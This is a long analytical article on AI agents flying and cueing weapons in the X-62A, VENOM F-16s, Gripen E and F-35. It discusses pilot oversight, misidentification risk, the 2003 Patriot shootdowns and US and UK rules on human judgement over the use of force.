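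The Air Force's Have Heat tests fill part of the gap that the 2025 paper described, since real sensor data contain noise and interruptions that simulated data may not. But Lockheed Martin says the AI worked "reliably" without giving the number of attempts, and the 27 intercepts could have come from 27 attempts or from 40. The company also doesn't say whether the T-38 tried to escape or deceive the sensor. Cloud can block infrared, so a clear desert sky is among the easier places to use an infrared sensor.

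The division of work changes when the agent locks onto the target as well as flying the aircraft. If the sensor locks onto the wrong aircraft, the agent may fly a perfect intercept against a friendly one, and a pilot who watches only the flying will see nothing wrong. On the test range the target was a known T-38, but in combat the pilot would need a separate way to check which aircraft the agent was following.

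The X-62A's next upgrade is a radar, which the test wing expects to finish installing by the end of 2026. It also expects to make some limited flights by then and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* still lists the April intercepts among the aircraft's most recent tests.

The Air Force wants agents to control this radar directly. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that a 2024 Air Force request to industry asked for modes and combinations of modes that a human operator could not use. These could make the AI more capable but make it harder for the pilot to take over, because a pilot who disconnected the agent would immediately lose those modes and might also lose the target.

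### VENOM: a switch in a standard F-16

There is only one X-62A, so the Air Force and DARPA converted a group of standard F-16s to test agents on more aircraft, under a programme called VENOM. These aircraft began flying in June 2026, and an AI agent controlled one in flight for the first time in July. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes months of ground tests and many hours of simulation since 2024.

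The conversion kit connects to the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. According to DARPA (2026), the pilot moves between human and AI control with one switch. When the AI is in control, it acts unless the pilot intervenes. The switch makes it clear who should be flying, but it does not ensure that the pilot has time to take over.

Leaving the core software alone lets engineers replace an agent without altering the programs the aircraft normally depends on. It also gives the pilot a familiar F-16 to return to, but it does not make a new agent any more predictable.

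In its announcement, DARPA does not say how many flights the agent made, which manoeuvres it flew or how often the pilots switched it off. The July flights therefore show that the kit works in the air, but not yet how well an agent fights using it.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme will use the VENOM aircraft next. The programme focuses on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range and plans to test several AI agents in live flight. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in war and whether pilots can trust it.

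### Doubts at Edwards, and the programme's reply

Brig. Gen. Doug Wickert, who commanded the test wing at Edwards, told reporters that "fully robotified warfare" could be centuries away. He and the chief test pilot, Bill Gray, also said that AI-enabled aircraft were far from flawless, according to an article that Warrior Maven republished. The article describes frequent errors in experimental flights and says human pilots are still needed as a backup.

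It gives no error rates, so a reader can't tell whether a typical error was a clumsy turn or a near collision. It also describes the Air Force's next crewed fighter as still being planned, so it predates the F-47 announcement of March 2025, and the two men were not judging Have Remy or Have Heat. Wickert's estimate is about replacing pilots completely, so it has little bearing on whether a pilot should let software fly for the next thirty seconds.

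Gray's reasoning and Hefron's remark about the gaps between simulation and flight both support more flight testing. Gray told Copp that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork", and that delay in finding out also delays useful systems.

Valpiani accepts part of the criticism. In an interview with Prince for *The AI Test Force*, he said that machine-learning programs are hard for people to understand and may respond differently when given the same request twice. His answer is to test immature software inside firm boundaries. He said that because of the X-62A's boundaries, the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk", even if the software performs poorly.

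This is a good reason to test on the X-62A, but it is overstated. Two fighters passing nose to nose create some risk whatever the software does, and limits protect only against the dangers their designers accounted for. The argument also applies to tests, not combat. On a range, engineers can set the minimum altitude thousands of feet above the ground and end a fight when something looks wrong. A fighter that has to fly low to hide from radar can't keep that margin, and its opponent won't stop when the pilot disconnects the agent.

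The testers have released numbers for flights, test points, completed intercepts and takeovers that proved unnecessary, but not for lost dogfights, failed intercepts or simulated missiles that hit. There may be good security reasons for this, but the published record is bound to look better than the full one.

Test pilots aboard the X-62A and the VENOM aircraft have had the job of watching the agent. A pilot in combat would hand over the flying to do something else, such as identifying a radar contact or directing a wingman. McDaniel estimates that this pilot would need several seconds to take over, instead of one. Testers could measure the difference at a safe height by giving a VENOM pilot a demanding radar task, making the agent fail without warning, and timing how long the pilot takes to recover the aircraft.

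## The Gripen E tests: the AI manoeuvres at long range and the pilot decides to fire

In the X-62A's closest passes, a safety pilot had about a second to prevent a collision. Combat beyond visual range leaves the pilot more time, and in 2025 two companies tested a division of work that uses that time. Saab, which builds Sweden's Gripen fighter, equipped a Gripen E with Centaur, an agent made by the German defence technology company Helsing. Centaur flew the aircraft into a firing position and signalled when to shoot, and the pilot decided whether to fire.

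### How a long-range engagement unfolds

The engagement begins when a fighter detects its opponent with its own radar or receives the position from an airborne early warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and stays well away from the fight. The pilot then closes the distance, often climbing and accelerating, because a missile launched high and fast flies further.

Deciding when to launch is hard because the missile's reach depends on what the target does next. Suppose both fighters fly at 300 metres per second. The missile averages 1,000 metres per second and can travel 70 kilometres before it is too slow to hit a manoeuvring aircraft.

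| Distance at launch | Missile's flight if the target keeps coming | Missile's flight if the target turns and flees at once |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km | 62 km (hits) | 114 km (falls short) |
| 60 km | 46 km (hits) | 86 km (falls short) |
| 40 km | 31 km (hits) | 57 km (hits) |

The missile gains on a fleeing target at 700 metres per second for 70 seconds, so the target can escape any shot from more than 49 kilometres. This calculation leaves out the time the target needs to turn and the way a real missile slows down, but it shows the pilot's dilemma. An early shot may only make the opponent retreat, while a later one is harder to escape but requires the shooter to come within the opponent's reach.

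After launch, the fighter has to keep tracking the target and sending corrections to the missile until the missile's own small radar can find the target, perhaps in the last 15 kilometres of the flight. For a shot from 60 kilometres at an approaching target, this takes about 35 seconds. The fighter's radar faces forward, so the pilot can't turn right around during that time. He can turn about 60 degrees to one side, which slows the approach and still keeps the target in the radar's view. Even so, the fighters end up about 45 kilometres apart, where an opponent with the same missile can take a shot that the pilot can't outrun.

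The pilot then has to turn away from any missile the opponent has fired back. If he turns too early, his own missile flies towards the target's predicted position and may miss if the target has changed course, but if he turns too late, the opponent's missile may hit him. He may not know whether the opponent has fired, because his sensors can miss a launch at that distance.

Reflexes matter little at long range. The fighters approach each other at 600 metres per second, so reacting a second sooner changes a 60-kilometre gap by 1 per cent. A poor choice of height or heading a minute earlier can do much more harm. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, compared this kind of combat to "supersonic chess". The pilot has to plan ahead like a chess player, over two minutes or more, but cannot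 see all the pieces and has to guess what missiles the opponent carries, what he can detect and what he intends.

### Three flights over the Baltic

Centaur flew in a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 under Project Beyond. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, funded the project as part of its studies for a future fighter.

The pilot switched Centaur on, which gave it "full machine control" for combat manoeuvres, according to Helsing (2025). A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The Gripen E has one seat (Saab, 2025), so the pilot watching Centaur also decided whether to fire. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, was among those who flew with Centaur.

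On 3 June, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D, an older version of the fighter. *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials* (Donald, 2025) reports that the team varied the starting distance, speeds and angle between the aircraft. In some runs it also cut off command-and-control data so that Centaur had less outside help. This was a useful test because, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), both fighters otherwise had support from airborne early warning. The missiles were simulated.

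The scenario was still simple. Nilsson's (2025) conference slides, *AI on wings*, describe one aircraft against another inside a predefined combat area. The pilot knew who the opponent was, and the companies' announcements mention no jamming or false targets.

Centaur's inputs include the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. Its outputs include manoeuvres, messages to other aircraft and the engagement of targets. Leaving the decision to fire to the pilot therefore seems to have been a choice about authority, which a customer could change, rather than a limit of the software.

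The companies describe the signal to fire in different words. In the English announcement, reprinted in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". In the Swedish version, Saab (2025) writes that Centaur gave the pilot instructions to fire, while Helsing calls the signals "fire commands". A pilot can treat a cue as advice, but a command implies that the agent has already decided. None of the three announcements describes what the pilot saw, how long he had to answer or whether he ever declined.

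### An even score with no number of fights

It is reasonably clear that Centaur flew the aircraft and produced firing cues, since both companies gave dates and details and a government agency was the customer. How well it fought is much less clear, because almost everything published about its performance comes from the companies. Saab also has a financial interest in Helsing, of which it owns 5 per cent, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

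Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur. Wandt told reporters that "it is not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. In his slides from October 2025, Nilsson answers the question "Who won?" with "50/50…in May". He doesn't give the number of fights or say whether they took place in the air or in a simulator. The flight that Saab singled out as a test of Centaur's performance was in June. Because the missiles were simulated, any score also depends on the model that determined which ones would have hit. An even score is consistent with Helsing's claim, but it is weak support without those details.

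The companies also cite how much Centaur had practised. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that the agent had gained the equivalent of 50 pilot-years of flying in a few hours of computing. At 200 flying hours a year, that is 10,000 hours. Three months earlier, Nilsson had given a figure of 1.2 million hours, according to AIAA's *Saab to Install AI on Gripen E Aircraft to Assist in BVR* (2025). The two men may have been counting different things. Neither figure measures skill. Centaur trained by fighting itself, and the Go program KataGo, which also trained against itself, still lost to an unusual opponent.

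Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the aircraft used in the tests was "not a test aircraft", but AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) calls it a trials aircraft. Segertoft may have meant that it had the standard Gripen E computers and software, which would still distinguish it from the X-62A. The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical software, so Saab could add Centaur without changing the flight-critical software.

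That separation also made the work faster. According to the slides, the first flight came less than five months after the project started on 1 January. Helsing trained a new agent each week, and Saab tested it in a Gripen simulator and reported what it learned. But as with the VENOM F-16s, the separation does not make the agent itself more predictable.

### Approving a shot that the agent has set up

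Segertoft told reporters that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft" and that an agent frees "brain power" for other work. Firing in these tests required the pilot's consent, and at long range a pilot usually has time to decide. If he takes five seconds to check a cue, the fighters come three kilometres closer, and he can probably still take the shot.

But by the time the cue appears, the agent has already chosen the height, speed, heading and distance, and those choices can make it more dangerous for the pilot to refuse the shot. Suppose the agent has flown to 50 kilometres from the target and cues a shot, but the pilot declines because he isn't sure the target is hostile. He is now close to the distance at which he can't outrun a missile from the target, and he has no missile of his own in the air to put it on the defensive. If he had been flying, he might have stayed further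 back until he was sure.

The agent can also influence what the pilot knows. If the display emphasises the target the agent selected, the pilot may overlook another aircraft that would change his mind. And if the pilot and the agent rely on the same sensor data, an error in the data will mislead both.

The benefit Segertoft promised, that the agent would free the pilot's attention, adds to the difficulty, because the more the pilot uses that attention for other tasks, the less he knows about the shot.

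But a pilot who flies the approach himself is also busy, and may become attached to his own plan. If the agent flies, he could spend that minute checking the target's identity and looking for other aircraft, and might make a better decision than he would have made alone. That depends on how he uses the time, which testers could record in a simulator.

Asking for the pilot's approval earlier would also help. At 90 kilometres, the agent could display its plan to approach to 60 kilometres, fire, support the missile and leave to the north. The pilot would approve the approach then and the shot later. Until he approved the shot, the agent would have to stay far enough away for him to escape if he refused. The pilot would sometimes lose a chance to fire, but his consent to the shot would be much more meaningful. He could agree to such limits before take-off, as in a PACT contract.

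### What the pilot needs to see

To act on a symbol that only means "shoot", the pilot has to accept the agent's whole assessment. To judge the cue, he needs to know which aircraft it refers to, why the system classified that aircraft as hostile and how old the information is. He also needs the estimated chances of a hit if the target keeps coming and if it turns away. For his own safety, he needs to know how many seconds remain before he can no longer outrun a missile fired in return, and where the agent plans to fly after the launch.

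Research on reinforcement learning offers some ways to show why an agent prefers an action. One is reward decomposition, in which the agent predicts a separate score for each thing its designers reward or penalise. Suppose it compares firing now with waiting ten seconds:

| Choice | Hitting the target | Risk of being hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire now | +45 | −20 | +25 |
| Wait ten seconds | +60 | −50 | +10 |

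Firing now has the better total score. The separate scores show that waiting would give a better shot, and that the agent ranks firing now higher only because of the danger of waiting. If the pilot has good reason to think that the opponent has no missiles left, he can disregard that danger and wait.

A counterfactual explanation instead shows what would have to be different for the agent to choose otherwise. For example, the display might show that the agent would hold fire if the target were eight kilometres further away. The pilot then knows which fact to check and how large an error in it would change the agent's choice.

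Both methods describe the agent's calculation, which may be wrong. If the agent has misidentified a friendly aircraft as hostile, the scores can still look sensible. The pilot also has only seconds to read them, so it may be better to keep the in-flight cue short and study most explanations after the flight, when he can replay the engagement and compare the agent's choices with his own.

Saab plans to use language models to help people interact with its AI agents, according to UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*. A pilot could then ask aloud why the agent recommends firing while watching the other displays. But the language model would be explaining a different program's recommendation, and it might give a convincing reason unrelated to how that program reached it. It would be safer to limit the language model's answers to values taken directly from the agent, such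 as the scores in the table.

Testers could check whether explanations help by giving pilots in a simulator a mix of good and bad cues, with explanations for only some of the pilots. If the explanations help, the pilots who get them would reject more of the bad cues than the others, without rejecting more of the good ones. If they accepted more cues of both kinds, the explanations would have raised their trust without helping them tell good cues from bad.

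### Saab's own agents

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also developed its own agents and flown them in the Gripen E. One controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. AIN reports that the agents' tasks also include area assessment and denial, and battle damage assessment (judging what an attack has achieved). Saab intends the agents to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside the pilot's aircraft.

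AIN reports that the flights had been going on for around two years. That would put the earliest in about autumn 2024, before the Centaur flight described in Nilsson's slides as the first by an AI in a fully certified series aircraft. Both accounts could be right if the early flights used a development aircraft, or if "around two years" was rounded up.

Nilsson told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational deployment, and that the remaining delay was the time FMV and the air force needed to absorb them. He thought this could take "months, or single digits of years". Shephard Media's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use to be possible within months. Operational testing would be a much smaller step than relying on the agents in combat.

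The reports of the announcement contain no scores, failure rates or counts of pilot takeovers, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the agents are ready. According to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, Nilsson said that flying the agents was easier than turning that success into a reliable capability that can keep learning and improving.

Saab uses a training system called the AI Fighter Pilot Academy and a new computing centre that it part-owns. The company says the centre can run a simulated one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older computers needed for 1,200 runs. That many runs could expose rare mistakes, provided the simulator includes the conditions that cause them. If the simulator gives an enemy missile too short a range, for instance, an agent could learn to turn away too late, however much it practised.

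## Identifying the target and releasing the weapon: the F-35 test and the rules on human judgement

In the Gripen tests, the pilot already knew who his opponent was. In combat, a pilot first has to identify the aircraft or radar ahead, and if he gets that wrong, requiring his approval for the shot won't prevent an attack on the wrong target. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that a machine-learning model had produced its own combat identification in flight and put it on an F-35 pilot's display, which the company called a first.

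### A second opinion in the cockpit

F-35 pilots expect to fight opponents they can't see. The aircraft picks up emissions from radars and radios, compares them with an onboard library of known signals, and shows each source, or emitter, as an icon. This works badly when a signal matches several entries in the library or none. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, gives an example from 2022 patrols along NATO's eastern border. Col. Craig Andrle, who then led an F-35 wing, knew from intelligence that he was looking at an SA-20, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile system, but his jet did not identify it. He thought the SA-20's radar might be using a war reserve mode, a way of transmitting that its owner hides in peacetime.

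In Project Overwatch, Lockheed Martin tested an AI model for identifying unknown contacts on an F-35 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The company reports that the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters", which probably means that it chose between possible sources of a signal when the signal alone left doubt. The model was small enough to run on the jet's own computers, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw both the existing system's identification and the model's.

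After the flight, engineers labelled the new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. Normally the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida analyses new signals and sends updated files to aircraft around the world. Breaking Defense reports that this can take months for older aircraft and hours for a growing number of newer systems. The "within minutes" figure in Lockheed Martin's announcement covers only the retraining, and nobody has published how long the whole update took, including collecting the data and loading the aircraft.

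The company also gives no error rates. A pilot would want to know how often the model named the wrong emitter, and above all how often it mistook a friendly or civilian emitter for an enemy one. It would also help to know how often the two systems disagreed and which was right. Lockheed Martin paid for the project itself, without an Air Force contract. It claims that the model reduced the pilot's decision time but gives no measurement, and a faster decision is an improvement only if the identification is correct.

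Showing both identifications is a sensible precaution, because the pilot can see from a disagreement that the identification is uncertain. But the pilot may trust agreement too much. Lockheed Martin calls the new identification "independent", yet both systems run on the same aircraft and probably rely on the same antennas, so one deceptive signal could make both wrong.

The Jerusalem Post notes that the pilot still reviews the output and remains responsible for the final decision. Of Parasuraman's four stages, Overwatch automates analysis and leaves the choice and the action to the pilot. But the pilot has no independent way to examine a radio signal, and so may have little basis for rejecting the software's output.

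### Why identification is hard to learn

An emission can show what kind of radar is transmitting, but not always whose it is. Greece, a NATO member, operates a version of the SA-20, and both Russia and Ukraine fly the Su-27 fighter. To decide whose side a contact is on, a crew combines its type with other evidence, such as where it took off, how it is flying and whether it replies to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. IFF equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the aircraft may be a civilian one without military codes.

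Training a model also requires examples, and air forces hide the ones that matter most. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) cites a 2025 report which warned that military AI can be unreliable for this reason. Developers can record thousands of hours of their own radars and civilian traffic, but perhaps only a few minutes of an enemy radar in its wartime mode, or none. Unless its designers include an "unknown" class, a simple classifier will also label a new type of signal as the known type it most resembles.

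Rapid retraining solves part of this problem. It helps the second aircraft to meet a new signal, but not the first, whose pilot has to survive the encounter and return with the recording. Retraining also depends on engineers labelling signals correctly. If they mark a friendly emitter as hostile, the next update could spread the mistake to every aircraft that receives it. The enemy could also broadcast misleading signals in peacetime so that the model learns false patterns.

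Even a well-trained model can't decide how certain a pilot should be before firing. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting down a friend or a civilian, and *E* the cost of letting an enemy go. Firing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *E*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *E*).

If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, the pilot should be more than 90 per cent sure. If the contact may be about to attack an airliner, sparing it becomes much worse, and if *F* is then only three times *E*, 75 per cent is enough. Commanders make this judgement when they write the rules of engagement, which state when a crew may fire. A program that shows only the word "hostile" has applied its own threshold, and the pilot needs to know whether it matches the commanders' threshold.

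### When most "hostile" calls are wrong

As with pilot overload, an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. The table shows the results for a hypothetical classifier that correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 95 per cent of all others, using 1,000 contacts in three illustrative situations.

| Hostile contacts among 1,000 | Correct "hostile" calls | False "hostile" calls | Share of "hostile" calls that are wrong |
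|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. In the last row it still finds 19 of the 20 enemies, but it also calls 49 of the 980 friendly or neutral aircraft "hostile", and a pilot who fired on every "hostile" call would attack all 49. For 90 per cent of those calls to be correct with so few enemies, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 20 to about one in 460.

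A second check can catch most of the classifier's false hostile calls if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose another sensor, also right 95 per cent of the time, examines the 68 contacts that the classifier called hostile. It would confirm about 18 of the enemies and only two or three of the others, so about 12 per cent of the confirmed calls would be wrong. If both checks fail on the same signals, the second check's agreement adds almost no evidence that a contact is hostile.

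The share of contacts that are hostile also changes during a war. Many contacts over an enemy airfield may be hostile on the first night, but almost none near a friendly base will be a week later, after the enemy's air force has stopped flying. A pilot who learned to trust the software on the first night may keep trusting it, although its "hostile" calls are now mostly mistakes. The software could account for location and recent enemy activity, but it would then be more likely to miss an enemy who attacks from an unexpected direction.

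### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq produced almost exactly this situation. Iraq's air force did not fly, but many coalition aircraft did. The U.S. Army defended troops and bases with Patriot, a missile system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classified each radar track and could recommend an engagement or carry it out automatically.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado GR4A that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as it descended towards the airfield. The Patriot crew checked for an IFF reply and received none.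 They believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad, because they covered many types from around the world, that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had little information about other air traffic. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and not taught them to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the battery crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

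On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18C over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. U.S. Central Command's investigation concluded that Patriot personnel had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Scharre (2018) writes in *Army of None* that the system displayed an incoming missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. In his account, the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched once the launchers were ready, without anyone giving an order to fire.

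People approved the machine's proposal to fire on the Tornado, which is action by consent. In Scharre's account, people unintentionally let the machine launch the missile that killed White, which is closer to action by exception. A rule requiring approval would have addressed the launch that killed White, but requiring approval did not save the Tornado's crew.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's wider record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more control. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. With so many friendly flights in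 view of so many radars, even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone.

Hawley (2017), a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* that crews had practised drills rather than learning to judge when the system might be wrong. That is a reasonable explanation for why they deferred to it, although two incidents can't show how often other crews questioned the computer and were right. Experiments give better evidence on how readily people defer to automation.

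### How far the lesson reaches into a cockpit

A Patriot crew sits in a van and knows its surroundings mainly through the system's displays. A fighter pilot has more choices than a crew that believes a missile is coming. The pilot can leave, or can test an identification by turning to view the contact from another angle or asking a wingman or an airborne controller what they see. The pilot may sometimes be able to fly close enough to look.

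In other respects the pilot is worse off. He may be alone, under physical strain and busy with several other tasks. He also travels hundreds of metres every second, so waiting may bring him within range of an enemy missile. Pilots make this kind of mistake too. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

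Learned software makes misidentifications harder to investigate. The inquiry into the Tornado could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile and conclude that they were too broad, but a neural network has no list of criteria to examine. Investigators could replay the recorded signals and see that the model gets them wrong, but they might not be able to say which other aircraft it would misidentify. If engineers had retrained the model since the accident, investigators would also need a copy of the version that flew.

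### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on human judgement in the use of weapons is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers both crewed and uncrewed armed aircraft. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive divides weapons according to who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a model of aircraft is not.

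Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Several kinds of system don't need this review. Applied to a crewed fighter, the definitions appear to give these results:

| Arrangement | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The software identifies contacts, and the pilot selects the target and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
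| The pilot selects one aircraft, and the software chooses when to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software shoots down incoming missiles while the pilot supervises | Autonomous, for defence of a crewed aircraft | No |
| The software jams enemy radars by itself | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |
| The pilot tells the software to attack any aircraft of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

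The second row is the most surprising because it shows that the directive does not require a person to press the trigger for every shot. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous system may automate. An agent like Centaur, which only cued the pilot to fire, could therefore release the missile itself without a senior review, provided the pilot had selected the target.

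It also permits homing missiles that lock on after launch, but crews must use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker finds only the selected targets. Even if the pilot identifies the target correctly at launch, the missile can still hit a friendly aircraft that flies into the seeker's view half a minute later.

The exemption for defence applies to supervised systems that protect crewed platforms against urgent or very heavy attacks, and only when they target materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Letting software act quickly against missiles seems safe because they have nobody aboard, but only if it identifies them correctly. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, a crewed aircraft, as a missile.

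The directive's main practical requirements are for testing. Developers must test the whole system against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, and operators must be able to understand the display and switch functions off. The directive also requires AI that engineers can reprogram rapidly, as Lockheed Martin did with its model, and suitable tests to confirm that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Lockheed Martin does not describe any such test between retraining the model and the next flight. Engineers could run every new version on a fixed set of recorded signals, including friendly and civilian ones, and refuse to load it if it wrongly labelled more of them hostile than the previous version did.

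### Forbidden, or left to commanders

The directive forbids few things outright. Commanders may not use weapons in ways that break the law of war, and they may not use or modify a system outside the exempt categories without the required approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for that approval if there is an urgent military need. When the Pentagon issued the current version, Michael Horowitz, then one of its policy officials, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

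It does not define an "appropriate" level of judgement, so commanders set much of what matters in the cockpit. They decide how certain a crew must be before firing, how many separate indications it needs, whether it may rely on a machine's identification alone, and whether the pilot has to see the target. These rules can change between campaigns, or overnight.

A Defense Department official described the policy more strictly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The official may have been describing current practice, which is easier to change than a written prohibition.

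### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a yearly review to keep pace with AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the January 2023 text remains the latest version known to be public.

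One aim of the memorandum, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American and allied forces if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. His concern applies to the Tornado case, where better testing of the missile criteria against ordinary friendly flights might have saved two allied airmen.

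Analysts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes only tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse the directive's categories. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This approach might bring an identification program under closer scrutiny even when a pilot makes the final choice. It would suit Overwatch, which doesn't select targets but could strongly influence the pilot's choice.

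A U.S. Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell what any new wording changes in practice, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a partial picture of how the department follows a related memo on responsible AI. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible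 AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring after deployment, nobody will notice when a change in the mix of friendly and hostile contacts makes an identification program less reliable.

### The British position

Britain states a firmer limit. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. Involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates, so a person need not approve each attack. The ministry argues that a ship facing hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a person can react.

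"Context-appropriate" leaves almost as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the American directive. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee asked the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. International discussions have not produced an agreed definition either (Congressional Research Service, 2026). British and American pilots in the same coalition could therefore fly the same F-35 with the same software under different rules about when they may rely on the software.

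### Must a person decide each shot?

The case for a human decision begins with the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the harm an attack may do. These judgements depend on context. An aircraft with an enemy radar might be defecting, or it might have turned away damaged with its crew preparing to eject. A pilot may recognise such a case even if it was missing from the AI's training data. Responsibility is also clearer if a person approves each shot. Finally, a faulty model could repeat the same mistake aboard hundreds of aircraft, whereas a person usually makes a mistake once.

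Semafor suggests that AI's faster reactions may one day make it untenable to keep a human in the loop. This is a good objection when it comes to the final seconds. If one side waits for a person and the other doesn't, the side that waits may lose aircraft. A pilot with two seconds and no independent evidence will also probably press the button because the AI recommended it, and then take the blame for its error.

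The 2003 shootdowns weaken the argument from speed. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and according to the inquiry, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. They fired early because the computer had wrongly indicated that they were under attack and they believed it. A false identification can make a situation seem urgent when it isn't, so a sense of urgency alone is a poor reason to skip the check.

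Most of the disagreement also concerns different moments in the same engagement. At long range, a pilot usually has time to decide whether a contact is hostile. In a close fight he may have only a fraction of a second to take a shot that will hit, but he has often identified the opponent before the fight begins. He could therefore select the target himself and let the software choose when to fire, which the American directive appears to allow.

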